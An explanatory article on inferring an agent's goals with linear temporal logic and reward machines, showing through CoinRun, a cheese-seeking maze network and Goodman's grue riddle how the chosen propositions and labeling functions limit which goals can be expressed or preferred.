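# Atomic Predicates and Labeling Functions in Inferring an Agent's Goals

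## How goal hypotheses are built from propositions and labels

Goal inference uses a record of an agent's actions to work out what the agent was trying to bring about. The agent may be a person, a robot, or a program that learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Such a program's goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) describe the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, as inferring a reward function from an optimal policy, where a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

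Many goals have stages. A robot that has to fetch coffee and then take it to an office should turn one way in the corridor before it has the coffee and the other way afterwards, so its position alone does not determine which way it should turn. Researchers therefore write candidate goals in languages that can express order and memory, chiefly linear temporal logic and reward machines. Both languages build goals from basic statements such as "at the coffee machine", which a person or a program has to supply.

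### States, propositions and labels

An agent's surroundings are usually modeled as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, as does the reward in the ordinary version. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … that results when an agent acts.

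A small example, the office gridworld, recurs throughout this literature. It comes from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a floor of 12 by 9 cells, where the agent observes only its coordinates and moves one cell at a time. The special cells are a coffee machine, a mail room, an office, decorations that break if the agent steps on them, and four marked spots A, B, C and D.

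An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no statement about a situation. The goal language uses it without defining it further. The office has a vocabulary P of eight atomic propositions, one for each kind of special cell. A labeling function L: S → 2^P takes a raw state and returns the set of propositions true in it, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. For example, L(3,6) = {coffee} because the coffee machine is at (3,6), while L(4,6) is the empty set because (4,6) is not a special cell.

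Applying L at each step turns a trajectory into a label trace. In an example from Parac and colleagues, an agent starts at (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and then walks down two cells to the office at (4,4). Its label trace is {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The trace omits the coordinates, so goals can be defined only in terms of this sequence of five sets.

Someone has to write the labeling function even in a gridworld, where it is little more than a lookup table. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran et al., 2019) gives one in full for a car that must reach a point B while obeying right-of-way rules. The labeling function L takes a whole transition (s, a, s′) as input, so a proposition can concern an action as well as a place. The proposition "stops at an intersection" holds when the action is "stay" and the car is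 at a location where it enters an intersection. "On a priority road" holds when the car was at such a location and its new state has a priority flag set to true. "At B" holds when the car's coordinates match those of B. Writing these rules required knowing that priority roads matter to the task, and the second rule depends on a flag that was already in the state.

Labeling is harder when the agent observes camera images. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) describe the labeling function in that setting as a map from pixels to symbols like "key" or "door". Researchers call making this connection "grounding".

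### Goals in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes "not", "and" and "or" from ordinary logic and adds operators for time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of labels, starting from a given step.

"Eventually" and "always" each apply to one statement. *Eventually coffee* is true if the agent is at the coffee machine now or at some later step. *Always not decoration* is true if the agent never steps on a decoration. "Until" joins two statements. *Not office until coffee* is true if the agent reaches the coffee machine and stays out of the office at every step before that. If the agent never reaches the coffee machine, the formula is false, even if the agent never enters the office. All three formulas are true of the five-step trace above.

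The operators nest, which is how the logic expresses stages. "Coffee, then office" becomes

eventually (coffee and eventually office)

and it is true if there is some step at which the agent is at the coffee machine and from which it later reaches the office. Standard LTL concerns infinite sequences. For tasks that end, researchers use a variant for finite traces, LTLf.

The number of possible goals grows quickly, even in a small part of this language. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) considers only instructions to visit K propositions in order. It counts M^K of them for a vocabulary of M propositions when repeats are allowed. The office vocabulary of eight propositions therefore gives 64 such goals with two stages and 512 with three. An inference method chooses among goals like these, and its hypothesis space is the set of goals it can consider. That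 space can be very large and still contain no goals about features of the office that the eight propositions leave out.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for a purpose other than goal inference. Programmers write reward functions, they observed, and then hide them from the learning agent, which can only query them for numbers. An agent that could see how its reward function was built might learn faster. A reward machine makes the construction visible as a finite-state machine. In the simple form, which the 2018 paper uses for its examples and which Xu and colleagues adopt, it is a tuple (U, u₀, P, δᵤ, δᵣ):

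- U is a finite set of nodes. (Many papers say "states"; Shehab and colleagues say "nodes" to keep them apart from the states of the environment.)
- u₀ is the initial node.
- P is the set of propositions.
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U is the transition function, which takes the current node and the current label and returns the next node.
- δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ is the output function, which takes the same two things and returns a reward.

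In the general form, the machine outputs an entire reward function at each step, and this function may depend on the raw state and action. The simple form has no access to the raw state or action, so two situations with the same label have the same effect on its next move.

A machine for "coffee, then office" needs three nodes. At u₀ the agent has not reached the coffee, at u₁ it has, and at u₂ it has delivered the coffee. A label containing *coffee* moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, and a label containing *office* moves it from u₁ to u₂ with a reward of 1. In every other case the machine stays at its current node and outputs 0. On the walk from Parac and colleagues, the machine runs as follows.

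| Step | Move | Raw state | Label | Node before | Node after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (4,6) | {} | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 1 | left | (3,6) | {coffee} | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4,6) | {} | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4,5) | {} | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4,4) | {office} | u₁ | u₂ | 1 |

The agent is at (4,6) twice, with the same empty label, but the machine is in u₀ after the first visit and in u₁ after the second, because the node records whether the agent has got the coffee. If the agent had skipped the coffee and walked straight down from (4,6), its trace would be {}, {}, {office}, the machine would never leave u₀, and the reward would be 0. Both walks end with the same move, from (4,5) down to (4,4), but the reward for it is 1 with the coffee and 0 without. A reward function that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state can't give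 the same move two different rewards.

Further conditions require more nodes. The first example in the 2018 paper adds the rule that the agent must not break a decoration, which requires a fourth node, a dead end where no more reward is available. Reward machines can also contain loops, as in a patrol of A, B, C and D that starts over after each round. However, they cannot count without limit. They distinguish histories only as far as regular expressions over the propositions can, so they cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has ever visited the mail room.

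*Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on temporal logic for specifying rewards, points out that the automaton built from an LTLf formula is a simple reward machine whose reward takes only two values. Methods that infer formulas and methods that infer reward machines therefore search overlapping sets of goals, and both use labels to do so.

Researchers learn or plan with a reward machine by combining it with the environment into a product whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a reward machine node. When the agent moves to s′, the node changes to δᵤ(u, L(s′)). The reward is Markovian again because the pair contains everything the reward depends on. The product for the office environment has 108 × 3 = 324 states, but an observer sees only the environment state s in each pair.

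### What an inference method knows beforehand

A goal inference method may or may not be given each of three things at the start: the list of propositions, the labeling function that specifies where each proposition holds, and the formula or machine that specifies how the propositions combine into a goal. In the office example, these correspond to knowing that "coffee" is a word in the goal language, that it is true at (3,6), and that the agent wants coffee first and the office second.

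Dewidar and Umili sort earlier work by two assumptions: that the temporal specification is given, and that the propositions are observable. The second assumption covers both the list of propositions and the labeling function. These are worth separating because a program can learn where each symbol holds even when a person has chosen the number of symbols, as in Dewidar and Umili's experiments with five symbols.

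In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their algorithm the propositions, the labeling function and the machines as input, and it learned only how to act. The following year, two groups set out to learn the machine.

Xu and colleagues studied an agent that sees labels and rewards but does not know the machine that produces the rewards. Their algorithm keeps a hypothesis machine H and lets the agent learn to act as if H were correct. After each episode, it checks whether H, run on the episode's label trace, outputs the rewards the agent received. If not, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards of every stored episode. It can use a logic solver to test whether a machine with one node fits, then two, and so on until one does. Deciding whether a machine of a given size fits is NP-complete, so for their experiments they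 used a faster procedure that starts from a large tree-shaped machine and merges its nodes as long as the result still fits.

For the exact version, they proved that the algorithm almost surely learns, in the limit, a machine that agrees with the true one on every label sequence the environment can produce. The proof requires that an episode be able to last 2^(|M|+1) × (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of nodes in the true machine. For 108 cells and three nodes, that is 2¹¹¹ − 1 steps. The office experiments used episodes of only 1,000 steps and the merging procedure, which the guarantee does not cover. Averaged over four office tasks, including "coffee, then office", the agent still reached optimal behavior within 150,000 training steps, while two other learning methods were at 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000.

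The car result is more informative for goal inference. The algorithm inferred a machine whose diagram differs from the true machine's, but the two give identical rewards on every label sequence the car can generate, so no amount of driving would distinguish them.

In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2019, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues learned machines for agents that see only the room they are in. They argued that the smallest machine that fits the rewards is of little use in this setting. In one of their tests, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either a red or a blue room, and the agent earns 1 for eating it. A one-node machine predicts this reward perfectly by outputting 1 whenever the label includes "ate a cookie", but it doesn't track where the cookie might be. They searched instead for the machine, with at most ten nodes,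 that best predicts which labels can come next. Agents with these machines came close to optimal behavior in two of three test environments, where the standard deep learning methods made little progress. Those methods received the labels too, so the advantage must have come from the machine.

Both groups started with the labels already defined. Toro Icarte and colleagues explicitly required the user to provide "a finite set of detectors" as the vocabulary, and conceded that finding proper detectors for a new environment might be hard. In *Reward Machines* (2020), two years after introducing reward machines, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues wrote that all existing methods for learning them "assume access to a correct labelling function", and that nobody knew how to learn a reward machine and its labelling function together.

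The learner in these studies also sees the rewards, which an observer of somebody else's agent normally does not. Shehab and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2025 and worked only from how an optimal agent acts after each sequence of labels. Their main inference can be reproduced in the office. At (4,6) the agent steps left if its trace so far is {}, and down if it is {}, {coffee}, {}. Because the agent acts differently in the same cell, the machine must be in a different node each time, so any explanation of the agent needs at least two nodes. But the observer can attribute the difference to *coffee* only because a labeling function had already marked (3,6) as coffee.

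*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) notes that authors still often take the propositions and the labeling function as given. For example, *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* starts from a fixed vocabulary and a known labeling function. Others have begun to remove this assumption. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) call the reliance on a predefined labeling function "a critical bottleneck" and recover the labels along with the reward machine.

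Taking labels as given is harmless if they preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, a condition stated by Parac and colleagues. A researcher who designs the task can ensure this, but one who is trying to discover a trained agent's goal cannot, because whether the labels are sufficient depends on that goal. For any method that infers goals expressed in these labels, it therefore matters what its designers supplied, what the method learned from the agent's behavior, and which goals it could not have proposed however the agent behaved.

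## The coin-seeking agent: what a missing predicate rules out

A researcher who chooses the labels before knowing the agent's goal has already guessed something about that goal. The video game CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018), shows how the guess can go wrong. A character starts at the far left of a level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting the single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

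### An agent that learned to run right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun from screen pixels, on 100,000 levels and for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. For the test, they put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the monsters and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

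When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the failure with a different learning algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In their version, scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to produce agents that collected coins anywhere.

An agent that runs right picks up many coins by accident, so its score is weak evidence about its goal. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the original agent earned almost as much as before. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested their own copy of the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only runs and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. They suggest the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters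 and lava. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it.

"The end of the level" is ambiguous, because the agent might have learned either to move right or to move to the wall that the coin stood beside in training. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached such a wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, so "move right" describes its behavior better. Training also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates peaked at the wall, and in a test on 950 images the coin's presence made no significant difference to them.

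The agent may not represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two helper programs, on levels with moved coins, to decide at each step whether the character should follow the original agent or an expert that could get the coin. The helper that received the screen image called on the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the original agent's internal features called on the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it, and tended to do so near ledges. They concluded that the agent's features don't represent the coin. This evidence is indirect, since a helper might fail to use information that is there. In the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, the coin's pixels sometimes affected the critic's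 output, though the end wall seemed to matter more.

An observer needs the predicate "coin" even when the agent doesn't seek coins. Without it, the observer can't state the hypothesis that the agent seeks coins, and so can't reject it.

### What the vocabulary {end} cannot express

Suppose an observer wants to infer such an agent's goal as a temporal formula or a reward machine, and has supplied one proposition, *end*, which is true when the character is at the right end of the level. A general fact limits what the observer can find:

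If two trajectories have the same label trace, every LTL formula over the vocabulary is either true of both or false of both, and every simple reward machine over the vocabulary gives both the same sequence of rewards.

The proof for reward machines is by induction on the step t. Both runs start at the node u₀. If the machine is at the same node in both runs at step t, it reads the same label ℓₜ in both, so the output function δᵣ returns the same reward and the transition function δᵤ returns the same next node. The two runs therefore have the same nodes and rewards at every step.

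The proof for formulas is by induction on their structure. An atomic proposition is true at step t exactly when it belongs to ℓₜ, which is the same set in both runs. If φ and ψ each have the same truth values in both runs at every step, then so do "not φ", "φ and ψ" and "φ or ψ". The same holds for "φ until ψ", which is true at step t if ψ is true at some step k ≥ t and φ is true at every step from t to k − 1, because this condition depends only on the truth values of φ and ψ. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ", so these cases are covered too. Every formula is built from atomic propositions by applying these operators finitely many times, so every formula has the same truth values in both runs.

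The result doesn't cover general reward machines, whose output may depend on the raw state. It also doesn't mean that the agent acts the same way in all situations with the same label, since the agent sees more than the labels.

Two 40-move runs illustrate this in CoinRun. In a training level, the agent reaches the end and touches the coin there on its last move. In a test level, it jumps over a coin halfway along and reaches the end on its last move. Under the vocabulary {end}, both runs have the same label trace, forty empty sets followed by {end}. "Reach the coin" is true of only the first run, so no formula over {end}, however long, can express it. The first run earned 10 and the second earned 0, so no simple reward machine over {end} reproduces both rewards.

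Without a predicate for the coin, more observation doesn't help the observer infer the agent's goal. Suppose the agent seeks coins. In the training levels, *eventually end* fits every successful run, so the observer has no reason to suspect that a predicate is missing. In levels where the coin is before the end, the agent takes the coin and the level stops, so every label in the trace is empty. The formula *always not end* fits all these runs, and the observer would conclude that the agent avoids the end of the level.

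The same limit applies to much simpler tasks. Krug and Neider (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that an ordinary reward machine cannot reward an agent for reaching a particular state unless a label marks that state. A vocabulary can also be too coarse. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102. A single proposition "at the yellow line" would have been correct in every training maze, but no formula built from it can express "reach something yellow", because the gem has the same empty label as bare floor.

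Langosco and colleagues had to deal with this problem in their own analysis. To check whether an agent in a 20-by-20 grid was pursuing any goal, they listed candidate goals and computed how probable its path was under them. The list had an entry for each accessible square, and they added one by hand for the goal square, wherever it was. Without that entry, no single goal on the list would fit an agent that goes to the goal square in a different place each time.

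### Adding "coin"

With the vocabulary {end, coin}, the two goals are *eventually end* and *eventually coin*. In the training levels both propositions become true at the same moment, so only two of the four possible labels occur, {} and {end, coin}. Exchanging *end* and *coin* anywhere in a formula doesn't change its truth in these levels, so observing more training runs doesn't help an observer choose between the two goals.

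*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this situation formally. Let R be the true goal and R̃ a proxy, such as reaching the end of the level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for R̃ gets a return under R that is more than C below the best possible.

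They then prove that rare exceptions may not correct a learner. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Training may stop at any policy whose return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training could stop at a policy that afterwards pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC of the true return. For example, this can happen if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.01. The theorem shows only that such a failure is possible. In the CoinRun experiments, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement.

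An observer who can move the coin can better infer the agent's goal, but a single run is still weak evidence. The script that always goes right gets the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the best coin-seeking agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got it in 71.7%. Seeing an agent get the coin once therefore raises the odds that it is coin-seeking by a factor of only 0.717/0.555, or about 1.3, and seeing it miss lowers them by a factor of about 1.6. The agent's movements are more informative than the outcome, as when it jumps against a wall with the coin behind it.

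The company Aligned AI produced that coin-seeking agent with a proprietary algorithm. The algorithm compared training images with images from the first 50 time steps of 50 new levels, where it received no rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person then looked at one typical image for each and picked the coin. Without that choice, an agent that tried to satisfy both candidates got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The person's choice therefore raised the rate by about six percentage points, which was possible only because the algorithm had already produced the right candidate.

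*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention to the same two kinds of agent. The test is whether an agent would act differently if an outcome were guaranteed anyway. The standard agent would keep running right even if the coin were guaranteed, so it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with varied coin positions passes the test. But someone has to name the outcome before running the test, and an observer who only has the word *end* would never test for the coin.

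### How the vocabulary decides what is simple

When several goals fit the data, inference methods usually prefer the simplest. Xu and colleagues, for instance, look for the smallest reward machine. For formulas, a natural measure of simplicity is length, the number of propositions and operators. *Eventually end* and *eventually coin* both have length 2, so they tie.

Now replace *coin* with a new proposition, *same*, which is true whenever *end* and *coin* are both true or both false. Nothing becomes inexpressible, because *coin* is true exactly when

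(end and same) or (not end and not same)

is true. But "reach the coin" now has length 10, while "reach the end" still has length 2. A method that prefers short formulas will choose the end. If the designer keeps *coin* and replaces *end* instead, the preference is reversed.

| Vocabulary | Length of "reach the end" | Length of "reach the coin" | Preferred on the training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
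| {end} | 2 | not expressible | end |
| {end, coin} | 2 | 2 | tie |
| {end, same} | 2 | 10 | end |
| {coin, same} | 10 | 2 | coin |

The last three vocabularies can express exactly the same goals, and the agent's behavior is the same in all of them. (*Eventually same* is also short, but it is true of every possible run in the training levels, even one in which the agent stands still, so it explains nothing about what the agent does.)

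Counting the nodes of a reward machine avoids this problem. Each label over {end, coin} corresponds to exactly one label over {end, same}, so a designer can translate any machine by renaming the labels on its arrows, without changing the number of nodes. However, the two goals are then tied again, because both need two nodes in either vocabulary.

Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in the middle of the twentieth century as the "new riddle of induction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents a case in which many emeralds have been examined before a time t, and all were green. Goodman defines an object as grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are grue as well as green, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies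 that the next emerald, examined after t, will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

If green and blue are the only colors, grue means (green and examined before t) or (not green and not examined before t). *Coin* has the same form in the vocabulary {end, same}, with *end* in place of "green" and *same* in place of "examined before t", which has been true of every case so far.

The definition of "grue" mentions a time only because "green" and "blue" are taken as basic words. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so the definition of "green" would mention a time. A rule that rejects words whose definitions mention a time, like the one Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947, would therefore reject different words depending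 on which ones are basic. The last two rows of the table have the same symmetry.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment: when two hypotheses have the same record, we should prefer the one whose words have been used more in past predictions, which favors "green" over "grue". Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, objects that the theory doesn't specify when two past hypotheses are the same, so it is unclear what to count. For CoinRun, entrenchment excludes *same*, which nobody uses, but it doesn't favor either *end* or *coin*, since both are ordinary words. Entrenchment also depends on how people speak, and a network that learned from pixels may not generalize as English speakers do.

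Other philosophers, including W. V. Quine, appealed to natural kinds, groups of things that really resemble one another. Cameron Buckner suggests in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that green things look alike to us because recognizing them was useful to our ancestors. That explains why people don't think in terms of grue, but it helps little with Buckner's topic, the features that neural networks rely on and people find incomprehensible. Scorzato also doubts that the physicist's "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, and notes that one can build absurd theories from natural kinds by adding a long list of exceptions.

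Scorzato traces the problem to a trick that works for any theory. One can collect all of a theory's assumptions into a single new symbol Ξ, and the theory becomes "Ξ = 0", which is as short as a theory can be. The equivalent in goal inference is a proposition *success*, which is true whenever the agent has achieved its goal. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both become *eventually success*, and all the difficulty moves into the labeling function. Scorzato proposes comparing the lengths of theories only when they are written in terms of directly measurable quantities. Observing that something is grue takes a color detector and a clock. Similarly, a program would normally compute *same* from a coin detector and an end detector, which is a good practical reason to make *coin* and *end* the basic propositions. But this reason depends on which detectors the designer can build, and the agent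 may have others.

Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), compares an awkward vocabulary to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy. He asks how fast descriptions in a given language grow as the learning problem gets bigger. By that standard, *same* is nearly harmless, because rewriting *coin* makes a formula at most nine times as long. But the formulas in the table have only 2 to 10 symbols, and at that size a factor of nine determines the ranking.

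### The price of more propositions

An observer worried about missing propositions could add more, but each one greatly increases the number of possible transition functions for a reward machine. A transition function needs an entry for every combination of a node and a label. With k propositions that vary independently, there are 2^k labels, so a machine with three nodes has 3 × 2^k entries, and each entry can be any of the three nodes. One proposition gives 3⁶ = 729 possible transition functions, two give 3¹² = 531,441, and three give 3²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹.

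These figures exclude the choice of rewards and count machines that differ only in the names of their nodes as separate machines. Growth is slower if at most one proposition can be true in any state, because k propositions then give only k + 1 labels. In that case, a third proposition raises the count from 3⁹ = 19,683 to 531,441.

Adding propositions lengthens the search, and it also makes the agent's goal harder to pin down if the training levels don't become more varied. With {end, coin}, the training levels produce two of the four labels, so they can test at most six of the twelve entries. For each way of filling in those six, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to fill in the rest, and all of them fit the training data equally well. If the observer adds a third independent proposition but the training levels still produce only two labels, 18 entries are free and the number of equally good completions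 rises to 3¹⁸ = 387,420,489.

A longer list of predicates might still omit the right one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the corresponding difficulty in science the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists choose the best theory they have thought of, but they have repeatedly failed to think of others that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. Langosco and colleagues could test "move to the wall" because they had thought of it, and they accept that other goals might also explain the behavior in their experiments.

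### Three ways to miss a goal

The three CoinRun vocabularies fail in different ways. With {end}, no formula can express the goal "reach the coin", so a method can't propose it however much behavior it is given. A poor fit may warn the observer, but a wrong formula may also fit perfectly. With {end, same}, the goal is expressible but ranked low. A run that contradicts the shorter formula can correct this, at least for an agent that makes no mistakes. With {end, coin}, the goal is expressible and ranked as high as its rival, but the training levels don't distinguish the two. More levels of the same kind won't break the tie, so the observer needs different ones.

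In their 2016 work on inverse reinforcement learning, Amin and Singh called the lack of distinguishing data "experimental unidentifiability". They used "representational unidentifiability" for reward functions that differ only in ways that leave the ranking of policies unchanged, such as scale. Neither term covers a goal that the language cannot express.

The failures occur outside temporal logic too. In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by giving weights to three features: cost, number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In two training examples, she picks a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain these choices equally well, and an assistant that learns them will look for expensive night flights. Better examples would rule those weights out,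 but no examples could teach the assistant to choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because this would require a new feature.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran into these difficulties in a real network. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. To predict which, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a "decision square", and listed eleven features that might matter. Ten were distances between landmarks, either in a straight line or along the maze's corridors. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the grid.

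Mini and colleagues then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Always predicting "reaches the cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, and six of the eleven features beat this on their own. Several of the six were near-duplicates, such as the cheese's distance to the corner square and its distance to the corner region, so their effects were hard to separate. The researchers therefore kept only the three features whose weights had the same sign in all of 2,000 random splits of the data: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both distances from the decision square to the cheese. Using these three, the regression was right 82.4% of the time.

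A theorist might have left out one of the three features, the straight-line distance to the cheese, because an ideal maze-solver would go by the number of steps instead. Yet the network seemed more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the regression accounted for the number of steps. The evidence is fairly weak. Dropping the feature reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and its weight was zero or had the opposite sign in four of the twelve sister networks checked. But if nobody had included the feature, the regression could not have provided any evidence about it.

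Mini and colleagues also found better evidence inside the network that it distinguishes "cheese". They examined one layer's 128 channels by eye and picked out 11 whose activity follows the cheese's position. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values by hand. However, these experiments relied on the researchers already knowing to look for cheese.

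Predictions from the three features are wrong for 17.6% of the runs. The network picks its moves partly at random, which may explain some of these errors, and unlisted features may explain others. In some mazes the network goes neither to the cheese nor to the corner. The regression only records whether it reached the cheese, so it groups these runs with the trips to the corner.

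## Inferring temporal formulas from a hand-written list of propositions

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when a robot has to work out from a person's demonstration what counts as doing a task properly. In a common approach that resembles the maze regression, researchers list the things that might matter, and an algorithm finds how they combine. The demonstrators are people or scripted programs rather than trained networks, so the researchers usually know the right answer and can check the inference against it.

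### Setting a table

A method published in 2018 by Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, infers LTL formulas from demonstrations. (This is Ankit Shah, not the Shah who replicated the CoinRun failure.) It considers only formulas made of three kinds of clause, all joined by "and":

- *always τ*, for a constraint τ such as keeping clear of an obstacle;
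- *if π, then eventually ω*, where ω means that a subtask is complete and π means that the circumstances call for it;
- *if π₁, then not ω₂ until ω₁*, for two subtasks of which the first has to come before the second.

The designers supply all the propositions, the labeling function, and the lists of possible constraints and subtasks. The algorithm has to find out which clauses belong to the task. It uses Bayes' rule, which gives each formula φ a posterior probability in the light of the demonstrations D:

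P(φ | D) = P(φ) P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) P(D | φ′)

The sum runs over every formula φ′ of the permitted form.

The prior P(φ) comes from a small program that generates random formulas. It includes each constraint and each subtask with probability 0.8 and then draws an ordering. Shah and colleagues tried three ways to draw the ordering. Prior 1 puts all the subtasks in a single sequence. Prior 2 splits them into separate sequences, with no order between sequences. Prior 3 arranges them in branching trees, where each subtask must precede everything below it.

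The likelihood P(D | φ) favors more restrictive formulas. A formula with N clauses gets a weight proportional to 2^N for each demonstration that satisfies it, and a small fixed weight for each one that doesn't. Adding a clause that every demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the formula's weight once per demonstration. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses, and it favored simple formulas that were true of every demonstration but captured little of the task.

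In the main test, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table with eight pieces, including plates, cutlery and a mug. They had to avoid a centerpiece. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists. For each piece, one proposition was true when the piece lay within a set tolerance of its proper place, and another was true when the meal being served required that piece. A seventeenth proposition was true when both wrists were clear of the centerpiece.

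In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), the correct formula has 12 clauses: one about the centerpiece, eight that require the pieces, and three that put the large plate before the small plate and both before the bowl. Prior 2 allows 394,353 orderings of eight pieces and about 202 million formulas in total, so the algorithm sampled 10,000 formulas instead of checking each one. The paper reports that the correct formula was among the five most probable for every size of training set tried.

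With prior 3 and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula contained the twelve correct clauses and a thirteenth that required the fork to come before the spoon. Only four demonstrations violated the extra clause, and each of the other 67 counted in its favor. Prior 3 also tends to produce long chains of subtasks. Shah and colleagues measure similarity by dividing the number of clauses two formulas share by the number that appear in either, so this formula scores 12/13, or 92%. It is still wrong about the task as the researchers defined it, but an observer who didn't know their definition would have good reason to believe it.

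The propositions already contained much of the answer, since the labeling function specified where the fork goes and whether the meal needed one. The algorithm learned only which of 37 possible requirements to keep: one constraint, eight subtasks, and 28 orderings, one for each pair of pieces. It could not have inferred that the fork goes to the left of the plate wherever the plate is, because no proposition compares the positions of two pieces.

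The form of the formulas can also rule out the correct one. In a simulated navigation task, an agent had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in that order, and points 2 and 4 at any time. Prior 1 requires a single sequence of all five points, so it gives the correct formula probability zero. Shah and colleagues knew to leave out prior 1 only because they had written the task. With either prior 2 or prior 3, the correct formula was among the top five after ten demonstrations.

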